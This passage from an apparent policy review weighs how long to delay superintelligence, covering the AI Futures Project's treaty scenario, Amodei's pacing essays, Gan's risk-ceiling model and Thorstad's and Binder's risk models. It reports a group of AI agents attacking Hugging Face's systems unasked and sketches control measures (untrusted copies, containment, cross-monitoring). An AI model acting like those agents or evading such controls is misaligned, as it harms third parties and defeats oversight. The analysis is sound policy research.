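Researchers then use millions or billions of copies of these systems to work on alignment, without assuming that the copies are trustworthy. The data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a system out would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries watch the work and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence, so the limit stays where it is until researchers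 have solved alignment.

Around 2040 in the story, once people are very sure that the AI systems are aligned, governments give them final control over powers such as launching nuclear weapons. Humans still make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says this is mainly for the sake of the narrative. He thinks that with trusted AI systems preventing war and cheating, people could wait until 2100 to build superintelligence if the systems advised it.

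The ten years are therefore mostly a deadline for building AI that can protect a longer delay, so people take one of the largest risks before superintelligence exists. If they are wrong about the systems' alignment in 2040, they will have given nuclear weapons to machines that might use them against humanity.

People alive during the delay gain a good deal in this story. AI systems soon do most office work, and governments pay everyone a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Alexander imagines a cure for cancer by 2035. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, have criticized the plan, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the plan, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." If medicine did improve this quickly, fewer people would die while waiting, and a longer pause would be best on Bostrom's own models. But the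 forecast is extreme, and a delay would harm the old and sick much more if AI at this level produced only ordinary medical progress.

### Why the authors stop at ten years

Alexander thinks the greatest danger of a longer delay is that the treaty would collapse. START and New START, the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia, together lasted a few decades before the second expired in 2026. By his count, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If governments spent fifty years doing nothing, they would probably return to the race they had tried to stop.

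The missing 1.5 percent of chips also limits how long a delay can last. A country that hid them could secretly train a dangerous military AI, which the AI Futures Project calculates would give it a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Hardware and algorithms would also keep improving until a university's computers could train a dangerous system, and inspectors would no longer know where to look. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers also become relatively more important as the risk from AI falls. Alexander thinks this would justify a somewhat longer wait than the other considerations, but still only decades.

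These are good reasons to expect the treaty to weaken, but they don't show that researchers can solve alignment in ten years. If they haven't solved it by 2040, governments must either trust the AI systems too early or hope that the treaty lasts.

Several commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted more time for this reason. One preferred Plan S, a stricter alternative sketched alongside the scenario, hoping to gain more than 25 years. The same person suggested a version of Plan A that would let algorithms improve but restrict the supply of chips, and thought this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. An author told another supporter of a stricter ban that Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

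Another commenter thought limits on data centres would fail because researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. This person wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers publish and to require security clearances. An author answered that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Someone else argued that if only the two governments had the algorithm, each could run it in secret, which might make the treaty less stable.

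A third suggestion was to use the extra time to make humans more intelligent. Kokotajlo's side accepted that this might help, but argued that greatly raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least forty years. More intelligent people might also build superintelligence faster.

The disagreement is largely about how difficult alignment is. One critic thinks we may be further from understanding it than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. The best reply is that counting calendar years is misleading, because AI systems could do tens of billions of years' worth of research in that time. This would be a huge advantage if people could tell good alignment research from bad. Otherwise, misaligned systems might produce a great deal of convincing but useless work, and another ten years of it might not help.

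### Whether governments would agree

Other critics think the plan is too ambitious for real governments. A commenter on the announcement argues that few politicians connect AI policy with a race against China, so they would see no need for a treaty. The commenter thinks that if politicians came to believe in superintelligence, they would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands. A participant in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubts that a document with such unfamiliar ideas would persuade policymakers.

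American law could be another obstacle. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog points out that Congress designed the Defense Production Act to make factories produce more, so a court might not let a president use it to make data centres do less. A new regulation usually takes 12 to 24 months to write, and a single judge could then suspend it. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* adds that the AI tools for enforcing a treaty will be weakest when the treaty has to begin.

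The political response to much milder proposals has been discouraging. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but that is a much smaller step than letting inspectors into each other's data centres.

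The plan is offered only as plausible enough to aim for. Alexander also argues that governments make large changes during crises, and that it helps to have a plan ready when one comes. These points answer the complaint that the story is an unlikely forecast, but they leave open what governments should do if a crisis comes and China refuses to sign.

In August the organization proposed starting at home. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American rules would also slow Chinese companies, which learn from American models and could steal their algorithms. It considers four options:

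- a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and published safety research, such as 70 and 25 percent;
- a rule that companies may use only AI models at least nine months old to do AI research;
- a limit on the existential risk each company creates, for example 1 percent a month, with independent experts judging the risk.

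The AI Futures Project considers the last option, a limit on risk, the best if governments can carry it out well. Fixed shares of computing power would slow development mostly while systems are still fairly weak, when extra time is less useful. A limit on risk would slow companies most when their systems became dangerous, and would also reward them for choosing safer designs. But it relies on experts to estimate the risk of something that has never happened, while companies press them for lower estimates.

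Even a 1 percent monthly risk limit is very high. The organization notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. In its example, these risk assessments reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If a domestic rule can do no better than that, the preference for a treaty is understandable.

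### A year or two

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked only for the tools to slow AI development and didn't say how long a delay should last. Someone who wants a ten-year delay could sign the letter, and so could someone who wants governments to be able to slow AI down but hopes they never need to.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment. He thinks slowing down made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any serious way. In his view, studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes today's models can teach researchers much more.

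Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take control of computers across the internet.

His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside AI companies and check whether the companies follow their own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. The last step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, if anyone can verify it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants to keep advanced chips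 from China so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown. The chip restrictions may conflict with the last step, since Plan A expects China to agree partly because it would get an enforced tie.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws to support the plan. The laws would require companies to assess risks, accept independent audits and admit evaluators. Speed limits would prevent AI systems from taking over the whole process of improving themselves. Amodei still opposes a pause, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

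The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports several of these measures but complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this last belief without defending it. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. He also thinks the companies have not fully kept their promise to give evaluators the same access as employees, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. If evaluators can't see enough to verify a slowdown, competitors have less reason to trust it.

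### How much safety a delay can buy

Amodei gives no estimate of how much a year of research would reduce the risk, and nobody has measured it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) studies what a regulator can promise without knowing that figure. The regulator sets a ceiling on the monthly risk of permanently losing control of AI. It also requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay might let a rival country overtake.

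The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This takes 18 months at full speed, so the deadline allows 30 months. A company divides its computing power among serving customers, improving its AI models and researching safety. Its safety findings reduce the danger from every later AI model.

In Gan's main example, the ceiling is about 5 percent a month for three companies together. Without any safety research, the danger from the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it almost six times. If they have all the computing power and match the productivity in Gan's central assumption, each halving takes 2.9 months and the work takes about 17 months. At less than 57 percent of that productivity, the work would take more than 30 months, and it would be impossible to keep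 both promises under any rule.

Gan finds a policy that keeps the risk of catastrophe low and preserves most of the value of AI services, provided safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the central assumption. An AI company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power doubles every six months, the same development work then needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. With research at the 69 percent level, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed under the central assumption. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

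The policy would be more disruptive than that 13 percent makes it sound, because customers would receive nothing for the first 30 months. The loss looks small over five years because services grow so quickly that most of their value comes near the end. Few companies could survive 30 months without customers, so a government would probably have to pay for the policy as well as require it.

Policies that give up less need research to be more productive. The table shows each policy's results if productivity matches Gan's central assumption. The last column gives the lowest productivity, as a percentage of that assumption, at which the policy fulfills both promises.

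| Policy | Catastrophe risk | Five-year services lost | Productivity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | None | – |
| A year of safety work, then all spare computing power for safety | 2% | 13% | 69% |
| A year of safety work, then the usual 5% for safety | 9% | 4.7% | 108% |
| 7.5 months of safety work, then 40% for safety | 8% | 4.1% | 100% |

The 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the year of permitted delay rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements. They come from its worked example, and it says it is highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. Gan notes that one group of forecasters put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent.

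Gan also has to infer how productive safety research is. The AI Futures Project guessed that independent risk assessments could cut the danger from 75 to 40 percent, and Gan treats this as the effect of a one-year pause in which safety research gets only its usual 5 percent of computing power. But companies under such rules might devote much more computing power to safety. If they had moved all their development computing power to safety for that year, the same fall in risk would mean that research was less than half as productive as Gan infers. If Gan's equations are refitted on that assumption, the policy with the 2 percent risk would break the monthly ceiling and leave a risk of about 15 percent, which is still far below 75 percent.

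A monthly ceiling gives little protection by itself. If companies stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. The low risks in the table come from doing so much safety research early.

Slowing down can be harmful if safety research achieves nothing, because people then spend longer exposed to dangerous models. In that case, reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's example. Making companies do their research with older models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes late, when the models are most dangerous.

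The model also partly tests Amodei's claim that better models make better research subjects. Even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, a one-year pause still works best at the beginning. Waiting helps only if much of the early knowledge also becomes useless for later models. If half of it does, the best pause begins about nine months in and leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing at once. But Gan's period starts with AI that can already automate software engineering, so the result is weak evidence about whether a pause in 2023 would have been too early.

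## How continuing risk changes the value of survival and of waiting

Waiting for safer superintelligence adds little danger if background risk is small or will soon fade. If that risk stays high until someone builds superintelligence, every decade of waiting adds a substantial chance of catastrophe. Continuing high risk would also lower the value of survival, because preventing a catastrophe this century achieves much less if another is likely in the next.

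At a risk of 20 percent a century, humanity has about an 11 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and a one in five billion chance of lasting ten thousand. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to average about 0.007 percent a century. So humanity is very unlikely to last that long unless the risk falls a long way, however careful people are now.

### The value of one safe century

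Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that high estimates of existential risk usually weaken the case for giving its reduction astronomical importance, whereas most people assume that a greater risk of extinction makes reducing it more important. His argument doesn't rely on an unusual moral theory and works even for someone who counts every future life equally.

He begins with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

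V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20 percent, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Suppose somebody removes this century's risk completely but leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. Humanity gets this century for certain, which is worth v, and starts the next one with the same prospects it has today, which are worth V. The total is v + V, so the gain is v.

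This gain is the same whatever the risk is. Halving the risk is likewise worth half a century, whether it falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. When the risk is higher, the effort is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter, and the two effects cancel. But a reduction of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5v if the risk is 0.2 percent a century, but only 0.005v if it is 20 percent.

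Thorstad tries several changes to the model that favor reducing risk. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, from 20 percent to 18 percent, would still add only five-ninths of a century's value. He also tries letting the value of each century grow with the square of time. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times the value of this century if the risk is 20 percent a century, and almost 50,000 times if it is 0.2 percent. Growth therefore adds most to the value of reducing risk when the risk is already low.

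A constant extinction risk of 20 percent a century has about the same effect as discounting the future at 0.22 percent a year. This discount reflects only the chance that later people will never exist. It therefore avoids the usual objection of philosophers who reject discounting, which is that it values people less because they live later.

Even one century of human survival has great value. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, which assumes a future of 10,000 centuries with ten billion people in each, $100 of work on the risk from superintelligence saves 100 lives. With a constant risk of 20 percent a century, preventing an extinction saves only about five centuries on average, so the same $100 saves 0.05 lives. That is 2,000 times fewer, but still twice as many as $100 spent on bednets saves. The comparison relies on Greaves and MacAskill's guess about how much the work reduces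 the risk, so it isn't strong evidence for the spending. But it means someone could accept Thorstad's argument and still think the world spends too little on preventing extinction, a view Thorstad has some sympathy with.

### If the danger passes

Removing this century's risk is worth far more under the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in every later one. A civilization that survives this century can then expect to last about 10,000 more centuries. Eliminating the 20 percent risk of losing those centuries is worth about 2,000v, which is 2,000 times the gain when the risk stays constant.

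The table uses Thorstad's formula to show how much the gain from removing all of this century's risk depends on a quick and very large fall in risk. Gains are in multiples of v and assume a risk of 20 percent a century until the danger passes.

| Centuries of high risk, including this one | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
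| 2 | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 83 | 820 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 28 | 269 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 30 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend but will probably live a long and happy life if she survives it. She should put great effort into surviving those two days. If she faced the same risk every day for a year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, and she might do better to enjoy the time she had.

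Removing this century's risk can be worth a lot even if the danger probably won't pass. Someone who gives the best case in the table a 1 percent chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20 percent, should value removing this century's risk at about 21v. With a 10 percent chance, the value is about 200v. Thorstad's argument therefore has its full effect only on people who are nearly certain that the risk won't fall far and soon. But nearly all the value in these averages comes from the best case, and no one can check how probable that case is. The larger estimates of future population had the same weakness.

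### Wisdom, distance and wealth

People who think existential risk is high usually blame technology, and future technology will be more powerful. So they need a reason to expect the risk to fall anyway, by a factor of 2,000 in the best case.

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularized the idea of a time of perils, thought humanity had gained power faster than wisdom and would be relatively safe once wisdom caught up. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it matures. Thorstad replies that neither writer explains how such changes would reduce the risk so much or so soon. If a country with 5 percent of the world's population became part of a united world, its government would be acting for twenty times as many people, so it would care at most twenty times as much about preventing extinction. Governments could also create bodies to speak for future generations,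 but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

The point about patience is persuasive, but the one about unity seems to understate how much unity would reduce the danger, since much of that danger comes from rivalry between governments. A united world would have no rival to aim nuclear missiles at, even if it cared no more about extinction than governments do now.

Settling other planets might also reduce the risk. If two planets each faced an independent 20 percent risk of disaster per century, the chance of disaster on both in the same century would be only 4 percent. Thorstad accepts that settlement would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. He attributes most of the rest to engineered diseases and AI, and these risks would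 not be independent across the two planets. Ships that carry people can also carry pathogens, and a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

Settlements around distant stars would be safer because even light takes years to travel between them, which would give people time to prepare. But this protection is thousands of years away, and the table shows that almost none of the extra value is left after fifty centuries of high risk. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, criticizes Thorstad's treatment of space but agrees that dealing with one risk at a time won't be enough, and suspects that humanity needs "a real game-changer".

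Thorstad takes the argument from wealth more seriously. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on health and safety, because another holiday matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. Aschenbrenner applied this to whole societies in a 2020 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. In his model, a growing economy at first becomes more dangerous, and people accept the danger because they badly want the income. Once they are rich enough to spend heavily on safety, the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed one for pollution.

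Thorstad objected that this model makes consumption the source of danger, when people who worry about existential risk mostly fear new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, because a system that could deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, answer the first objection with a new model, in which the yearly risk is

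risk = constant × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume, and x is the share of that amount they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a profitable but risky process. If policy stays the same, better technology always raises the risk. But because β is larger than α, a society that held its consumption steady and put all its growth into safety would become safer.

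Whether humanity can survive indefinitely then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If doubling people's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by more than half, the best policy gives humanity some chance of avoiding a human-made catastrophe forever. Otherwise, people keep wanting more consumption so strongly that a catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic evidence for the first case. In their example, risk is 0.1 percent a year today, rises for about another 25 years and then falls. Humanity's chance of avoiding such a catastrophe forever is then about 65 percent. They chose the date of the peak partly to make the graph clear, so that date isn't a forecast.

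This model gives a definite reason to expect the fall, but it assumes somebody chooses the best policy for everyone. Thorstad points out that each country pays the full cost of its own precautions while the world shares the benefit, and that most of the benefit goes to people who don't yet vote. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) gives similar reasons for expecting governments to spend too little on preventing extinction. Wealth doesn't solve this problem, because two rich rivals may both want a safer world and still build weapons that neither would have built without the other.

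### AI as the way out

Thorstad does not answer the argument that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that could manage every existential risk. He says in a footnote that answering it would need a paper of its own. Bostrom gives a milder version in which an aligned superintelligence helps countries avoid war and counters new biological weapons. Unlike space settlement, AI could do this within decades.

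If only superintelligence can end the other risks humanity faces, delaying it keeps humanity in danger for longer. If wealth or better government would reduce those risks anyway, a delay does much less harm. If superintelligence would leave those risks unchanged, making humanity safer is not a reason to launch it early.

Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of when to launch. Let h be the background risk each year, p the transition risk, and s the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks p. If developers wait another year, the chance that the launch succeeds rises by s × p. But there is a chance h of a catastrophe during that year, and in that case humanity loses the 1 − p chance of a successful launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as sp is greater than h(1 − p). The best time to launch is when

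sp/(1 − p) = h

which is the same as p = h/(h + s).

The model assumes that a successful launch ends existential risk permanently and that background risk stays constant until then. It counts only humanity's chance of survival, so it leaves out any benefits people might enjoy sooner from an earlier launch.

Bostrom's rule for people now alive becomes Binder's rule if we replace its death rates with humanity's yearly risk of catastrophe and set the risk after a successful launch to zero. If superintelligence didn't reduce the yearly risk, the highest transition risk worth accepting would be zero, and developers should never launch. So the impersonal case for launching at all depends on how far the risk would fall afterwards, at least if only survival counts.

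### One case under both views

Suppose transition risk is 20 percent today and halves every ten years, so s is about 6.9 percent a year. The table shows the best date on the impersonal view for several levels of background risk.

| Background risk per year | Best wait | Transition risk at launch | Chance of surviving both the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 71 years | 0.1% | 99% |
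| 0.1% | 38 years | 1.4% | 95% |
| 0.3% | 23 years | 4.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 7 years | 13% | 82% |
| 2% | No wait | 20% | 80% |

With a background risk of 0.1 percent, waiting 38 years raises humanity's chance of survival from 80 to 95 percent. The last two rows may also describe how a threatened government would think. If its leaders believed they had a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything in a war, and cared mainly about avoiding that, they would launch advanced AI at a risk of 13 percent. That is about nine times the launch risk that would be best for humanity if the true background risk were 0.1 percent.

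With lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, people now alive should launch under Bostrom's rule once the risk is below about 26 percent. The risk is already 20 percent, so they should launch now, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they waited 38 years, the launch would be much safer, but most of them would have died by then, and their life expectancy would be about 560 years.

The two views therefore recommend dates almost four decades apart. The dates would be closer if the death rate Bostrom assumes were lower, as it probably should be for the next few years. At a death rate of 1 percent a year, people now alive do best to wait about eight years.

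A ten-year delay would do much to satisfy both those who prioritize humanity's survival and those who prioritize people now alive. It would raise humanity's chance of survival from 80 to 89 percent, three-fifths of the gain from waiting 38 years. Compared with an immediate launch, life expectancy for people now alive would be 12 percent lower with Bostrom's death rate but slightly higher with a death rate of 1 percent.

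### Two centuries of waiting

In the online exchange about a thousand-year delay, one participant put background risk at one to three percentage points per decade. At 1 percent a decade, humanity has an 82 percent chance of surviving 200 years, and at 3 percent it has a 54 percent chance. Waiting 200 years would therefore reduce the chance of survival by 18 to 46 percent, even if the launch that follows is perfectly safe.

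Someone who puts today's transition risk at 20 percent would gain almost nothing from such a wait at the lower figure and would lose a great deal at the higher one. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept the wait at either figure, because even a 54 percent chance of survival is far better than the chance they expect from a launch today.

The best wait can be very long if the danger is great and safety research is slow. If transition risk is 95 percent today and halves every fifty years, and background risk is 0.1 percent a year, the best time to launch is in about 190 years. Humanity's overall chance of survival is then 77 percent, compared with 5 percent for a launch now. If background risk is three times as high, the best wait falls to about 120 years.

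These figures assume constant background risk. One reply in the exchange was that a world able to keep a pause for centuries would be good at preventing other disasters too. If background risk starts at 0.1 percent a year and falls by 1 percent of its current level each year, the total risk from waiting forever is only about 10 percent. In the example where transition risk starts at 20 percent and halves every ten years, this would lengthen the best wait only from 38 to about 44 years, but it would greatly reduce the harm from waiting too long.

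Bostrom, by contrast, thinks background risk will probably increase as people develop other powerful technologies. If so, a long wait is worse than it appears from the figures that assume constant risk.

### Growth and risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model appears to support faster technological progress. If technology stops advancing while some yearly risk remains, a catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924 conditions. The yearly risk might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons again, and with enough repetitions, one would end in catastrophe.

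If the risk will eventually fall, faster progress shortens the dangerous period. A ten-year jump in progress removes the risk humanity would have faced in those ten years. In one example, this raises humanity's chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, even though the yearly risk rises immediately after the jump. A revision by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concludes that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero, and that this rate "may easily be high".

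This is a good argument against stopping all technology, but it gives much less support to hurrying superintelligence. The jump moves every technology forward, including vaccines and others that make people safer, while a pause in AI would hold back one technology as many others continued. In their 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also separate the risks of developing a technology from the risks of living with it. If an experiment is equally dangerous whenever someone performs it, doing it sooner doesn't make humanity safer, and never doing it avoids the danger. Superintelligence is closer to this kind of experiment, except that safety research may make it less dangerous if people wait.

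The economist Charles Jones (2024) studied how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for growth. As Bostrom summarizes the paper, a utilitarian planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more.

A rough calculation shows how much the best time to turn off a risky AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, and growth stops when a planner turns it off. Suppose also that a year of life is worth five times what a person consumes in a year, about the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner report for the United States in 2019. The planner wants the best combination of survival and living standards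 afterwards. If doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, the planner should run the AI for 50 years and accept a 39 percent chance of extinction. If doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter, the planner should stop after six years, with a risk of about 6 percent.

People who already live comfortably have little reason to risk their lives to become richer. But an extra year of life doesn't lose its value as incomes rise. Jones finds that a planner should tolerate much more risk if the AI also reduces death rates. This result is close to Bostrom's case for launching AI early.

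### How good the estimates are

Only one of the estimates of background risk is based on a long record. Researchers cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner used the history of natural disasters and the survival of other mammals to calculate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. If this were the only background risk, the best wait on the impersonal view would be about 136 years in the example where transition risk starts at 20 percent and halves every ten years.

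The risks people create are probably far greater, but the figures for them are judgements. Ord's one in six comes to about 0.18 percent a year if spread evenly over a century. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction by 2100. Both figures include AI, so they overstate background risk as the timing models use the term. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization a 50 percent chance of collapsing by 2100, but it might recover. The 0.1 percent a year in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example matches an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern.

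Humanity's survival since the invention of nuclear weapons is weak evidence about the size of the yearly extinction risk. At a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, humanity had a 92 percent chance of surviving from 1945 to 2026, and at 1 percent it had a 44 percent chance. Survival was therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk, and it is the only outcome anyone could have been alive to observe.

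This uncertainty matters less for choosing a launch date than it seems to. In the same example, someone who believes background risk is 0.1 percent a year will wait 38 years. If the risk is really 0.3 percent, the best wait is 23 years, but waiting 38 years instead lowers humanity's chance of survival by less than two percentage points.

The speed of safety progress, the central unknown in Gan's model, matters more. If safety research achieves nothing, a 38-year wait with an annual background risk of 0.1 percent lowers humanity's chance of survival by three percentage points. If research halves the risk from AI every ten years, launching at once lowers that chance by fifteen points compared with waiting. On the impersonal view, waiting is therefore better if research has at least about a one in six chance of working that well. People could also end the wait early if research was making no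 progress. A long wait that achieves nothing is far worse for people now alive than it is on the impersonal view.

AI developers may be able to learn something about the speed of safety progress within a few years, by checking whether new methods catch faults in systems more capable than those the methods were designed for. Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking AI concern the other input to the calculation, today's level of transition risk. If he is right that this risk is low, Binder's rule favours an earlier launch.

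The value of surviving this century depends most on the risk that remains in later centuries, which is the hardest figure to check. If that risk is 0.01 percent a century instead of 1 percent, surviving this century is worth a hundred times as much. Humanity would have to survive for several hundred centuries to tell from experience which figure is right.

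## Whether later generations would choose more wisely

A long wait for superintelligence makes sense only if the people who end it are likely to decide better than people would today. "Wiser" could mean that they know more about AI safety, have better values, live under better institutions, or are individually more capable. These don't always improve together. Germany had far better physics and chemistry in 1938 than in 1900, but a far worse government.

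The improvement also has to be large enough to offset the risk of waiting. Suppose launching now carries a transition risk of 20 percent, and background risk is 0.1 percent a year. Humanity then has about a 90 percent chance of lasting through a century of delay, so waiting that long improves its overall chance of survival only if the people who launch in a hundred years can get transition risk below about 12 percent.

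### Knowledge and the people who produce it

The best evidence that later generations would choose more wisely is that knowledge accumulates. Engineers who design aircraft today can read the investigations of earlier crashes, so they avoid mistakes that more talented engineers once made. If AI safety research accumulates in the same way, people in 2060 will know more than people in 2030, even if they are no better in any other respect.

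Accumulating knowledge depends on practice, though. When American engineers needed more of a secret warhead material code-named Fogbank in the 2000s, they found few records of the process, and almost everyone who had made it had left. Relearning the process delayed work on the warhead by about a year. During a halt on powerful AI, researchers could lose this kind of practical skill even if the textbooks remained available. Aircraft designers also learned most from investigating crashes, but AI researchers could not investigate a long series of failed superintelligences.

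Later generations may also have fewer people to do research. In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso project that world population will peak within decades at around ten billion and then shrink for as long as birth rates stay below replacement. At 1.6 children per woman, roughly the current American rate, each generation would be almost a quarter smaller than the last, and ten billion people would become fewer than one billion in about ten generations.

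Charles Jones worked out what this could do to discovery in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In a simple version of his model, A is the stock of ideas and N is the number of people, and

growth rate of ideas = constant × N / A^β

New ideas get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows, and β measures how much harder. If the population shrinks forever at a rate η, and ideas are growing at a rate g today, the stock can never exceed (1 + βg/η)^(1/β) times its present size. If g is 2 percent a year, η is 1 percent a year and β is 3, the stock never quite doubles, and three-quarters of the gain comes in the first century.

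This objection is serious if the wait is a thousand years, but weak if it is only thirty, since world population will probably still be growing then. Even over centuries, Jones's ceiling applies to the total stock of ideas, not to each field separately. AI safety employs so few people now that a world with half the population could have many times more researchers in the field, if people wanted that. AI systems well short of superintelligence might also do some of the research.

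Birth rates could also recover because communities with large families, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, make up a growing share of the population. That would avert the decline, but the people who eventually decided about superintelligence might then have quite different values from those who chose to wait.

### Abolition and moral progress

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell give a reason to expect better values under the right conditions. They are answering writers who think evolution has left people unable to care much about outsiders. Some water fleas grow armour only when they detect predators. Buchanan and Powell think hostility to outsiders works similarly, developing when people detect signs of attack, disease or fierce competition and staying dormant when life is secure.

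An earlier article, *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (Buchanan and Powell, 2016), says that people respond to these signs as they grow up. If so, a frightening decade could affect a society's morals for as long as the children of that decade live. The theory therefore supports waiting if the delay is peaceful and prosperous, but it doesn't predict that people improve simply because time passes.

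Buchanan and Powell count the decline of slavery among the clearest cases of moral progress. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill uses the same case to argue that such progress can depend on luck. He first rejects the theory that slavery was already ending for economic reasons. Slave traders took more Africans across the Atlantic in the 1820s than in any other decade except the 1780s. When Britain freed the people enslaved in its colonies, the price of sugar rose by about half, and the government paid slave owners £20 million, equal to 40 percent of its annual spending.

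MacAskill also doubts that a long moral trend made abolition inevitable. Slavery in China returned repeatedly after rulers tried to reform or end it. Napoleon reversed France's first abolition after eight years. Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers, who at their peak made up a quarter of its workforce. Because abolition spread around the world in a single wave, historians have no independent cases to compare.

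MacAskill relies heavily on the historian Christopher Brown, who told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", though he stressed that nobody can prove this. Brown thinks the improbable step was the start of an organized movement, and that once people were contesting slavery in every generation, some kind of legal attack on it became far more likely. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, notes that Brown emphasizes an unusual moment, when the loss of the American colonies had made Britons question their empire, while MacAskill emphasizes the choices of activists.

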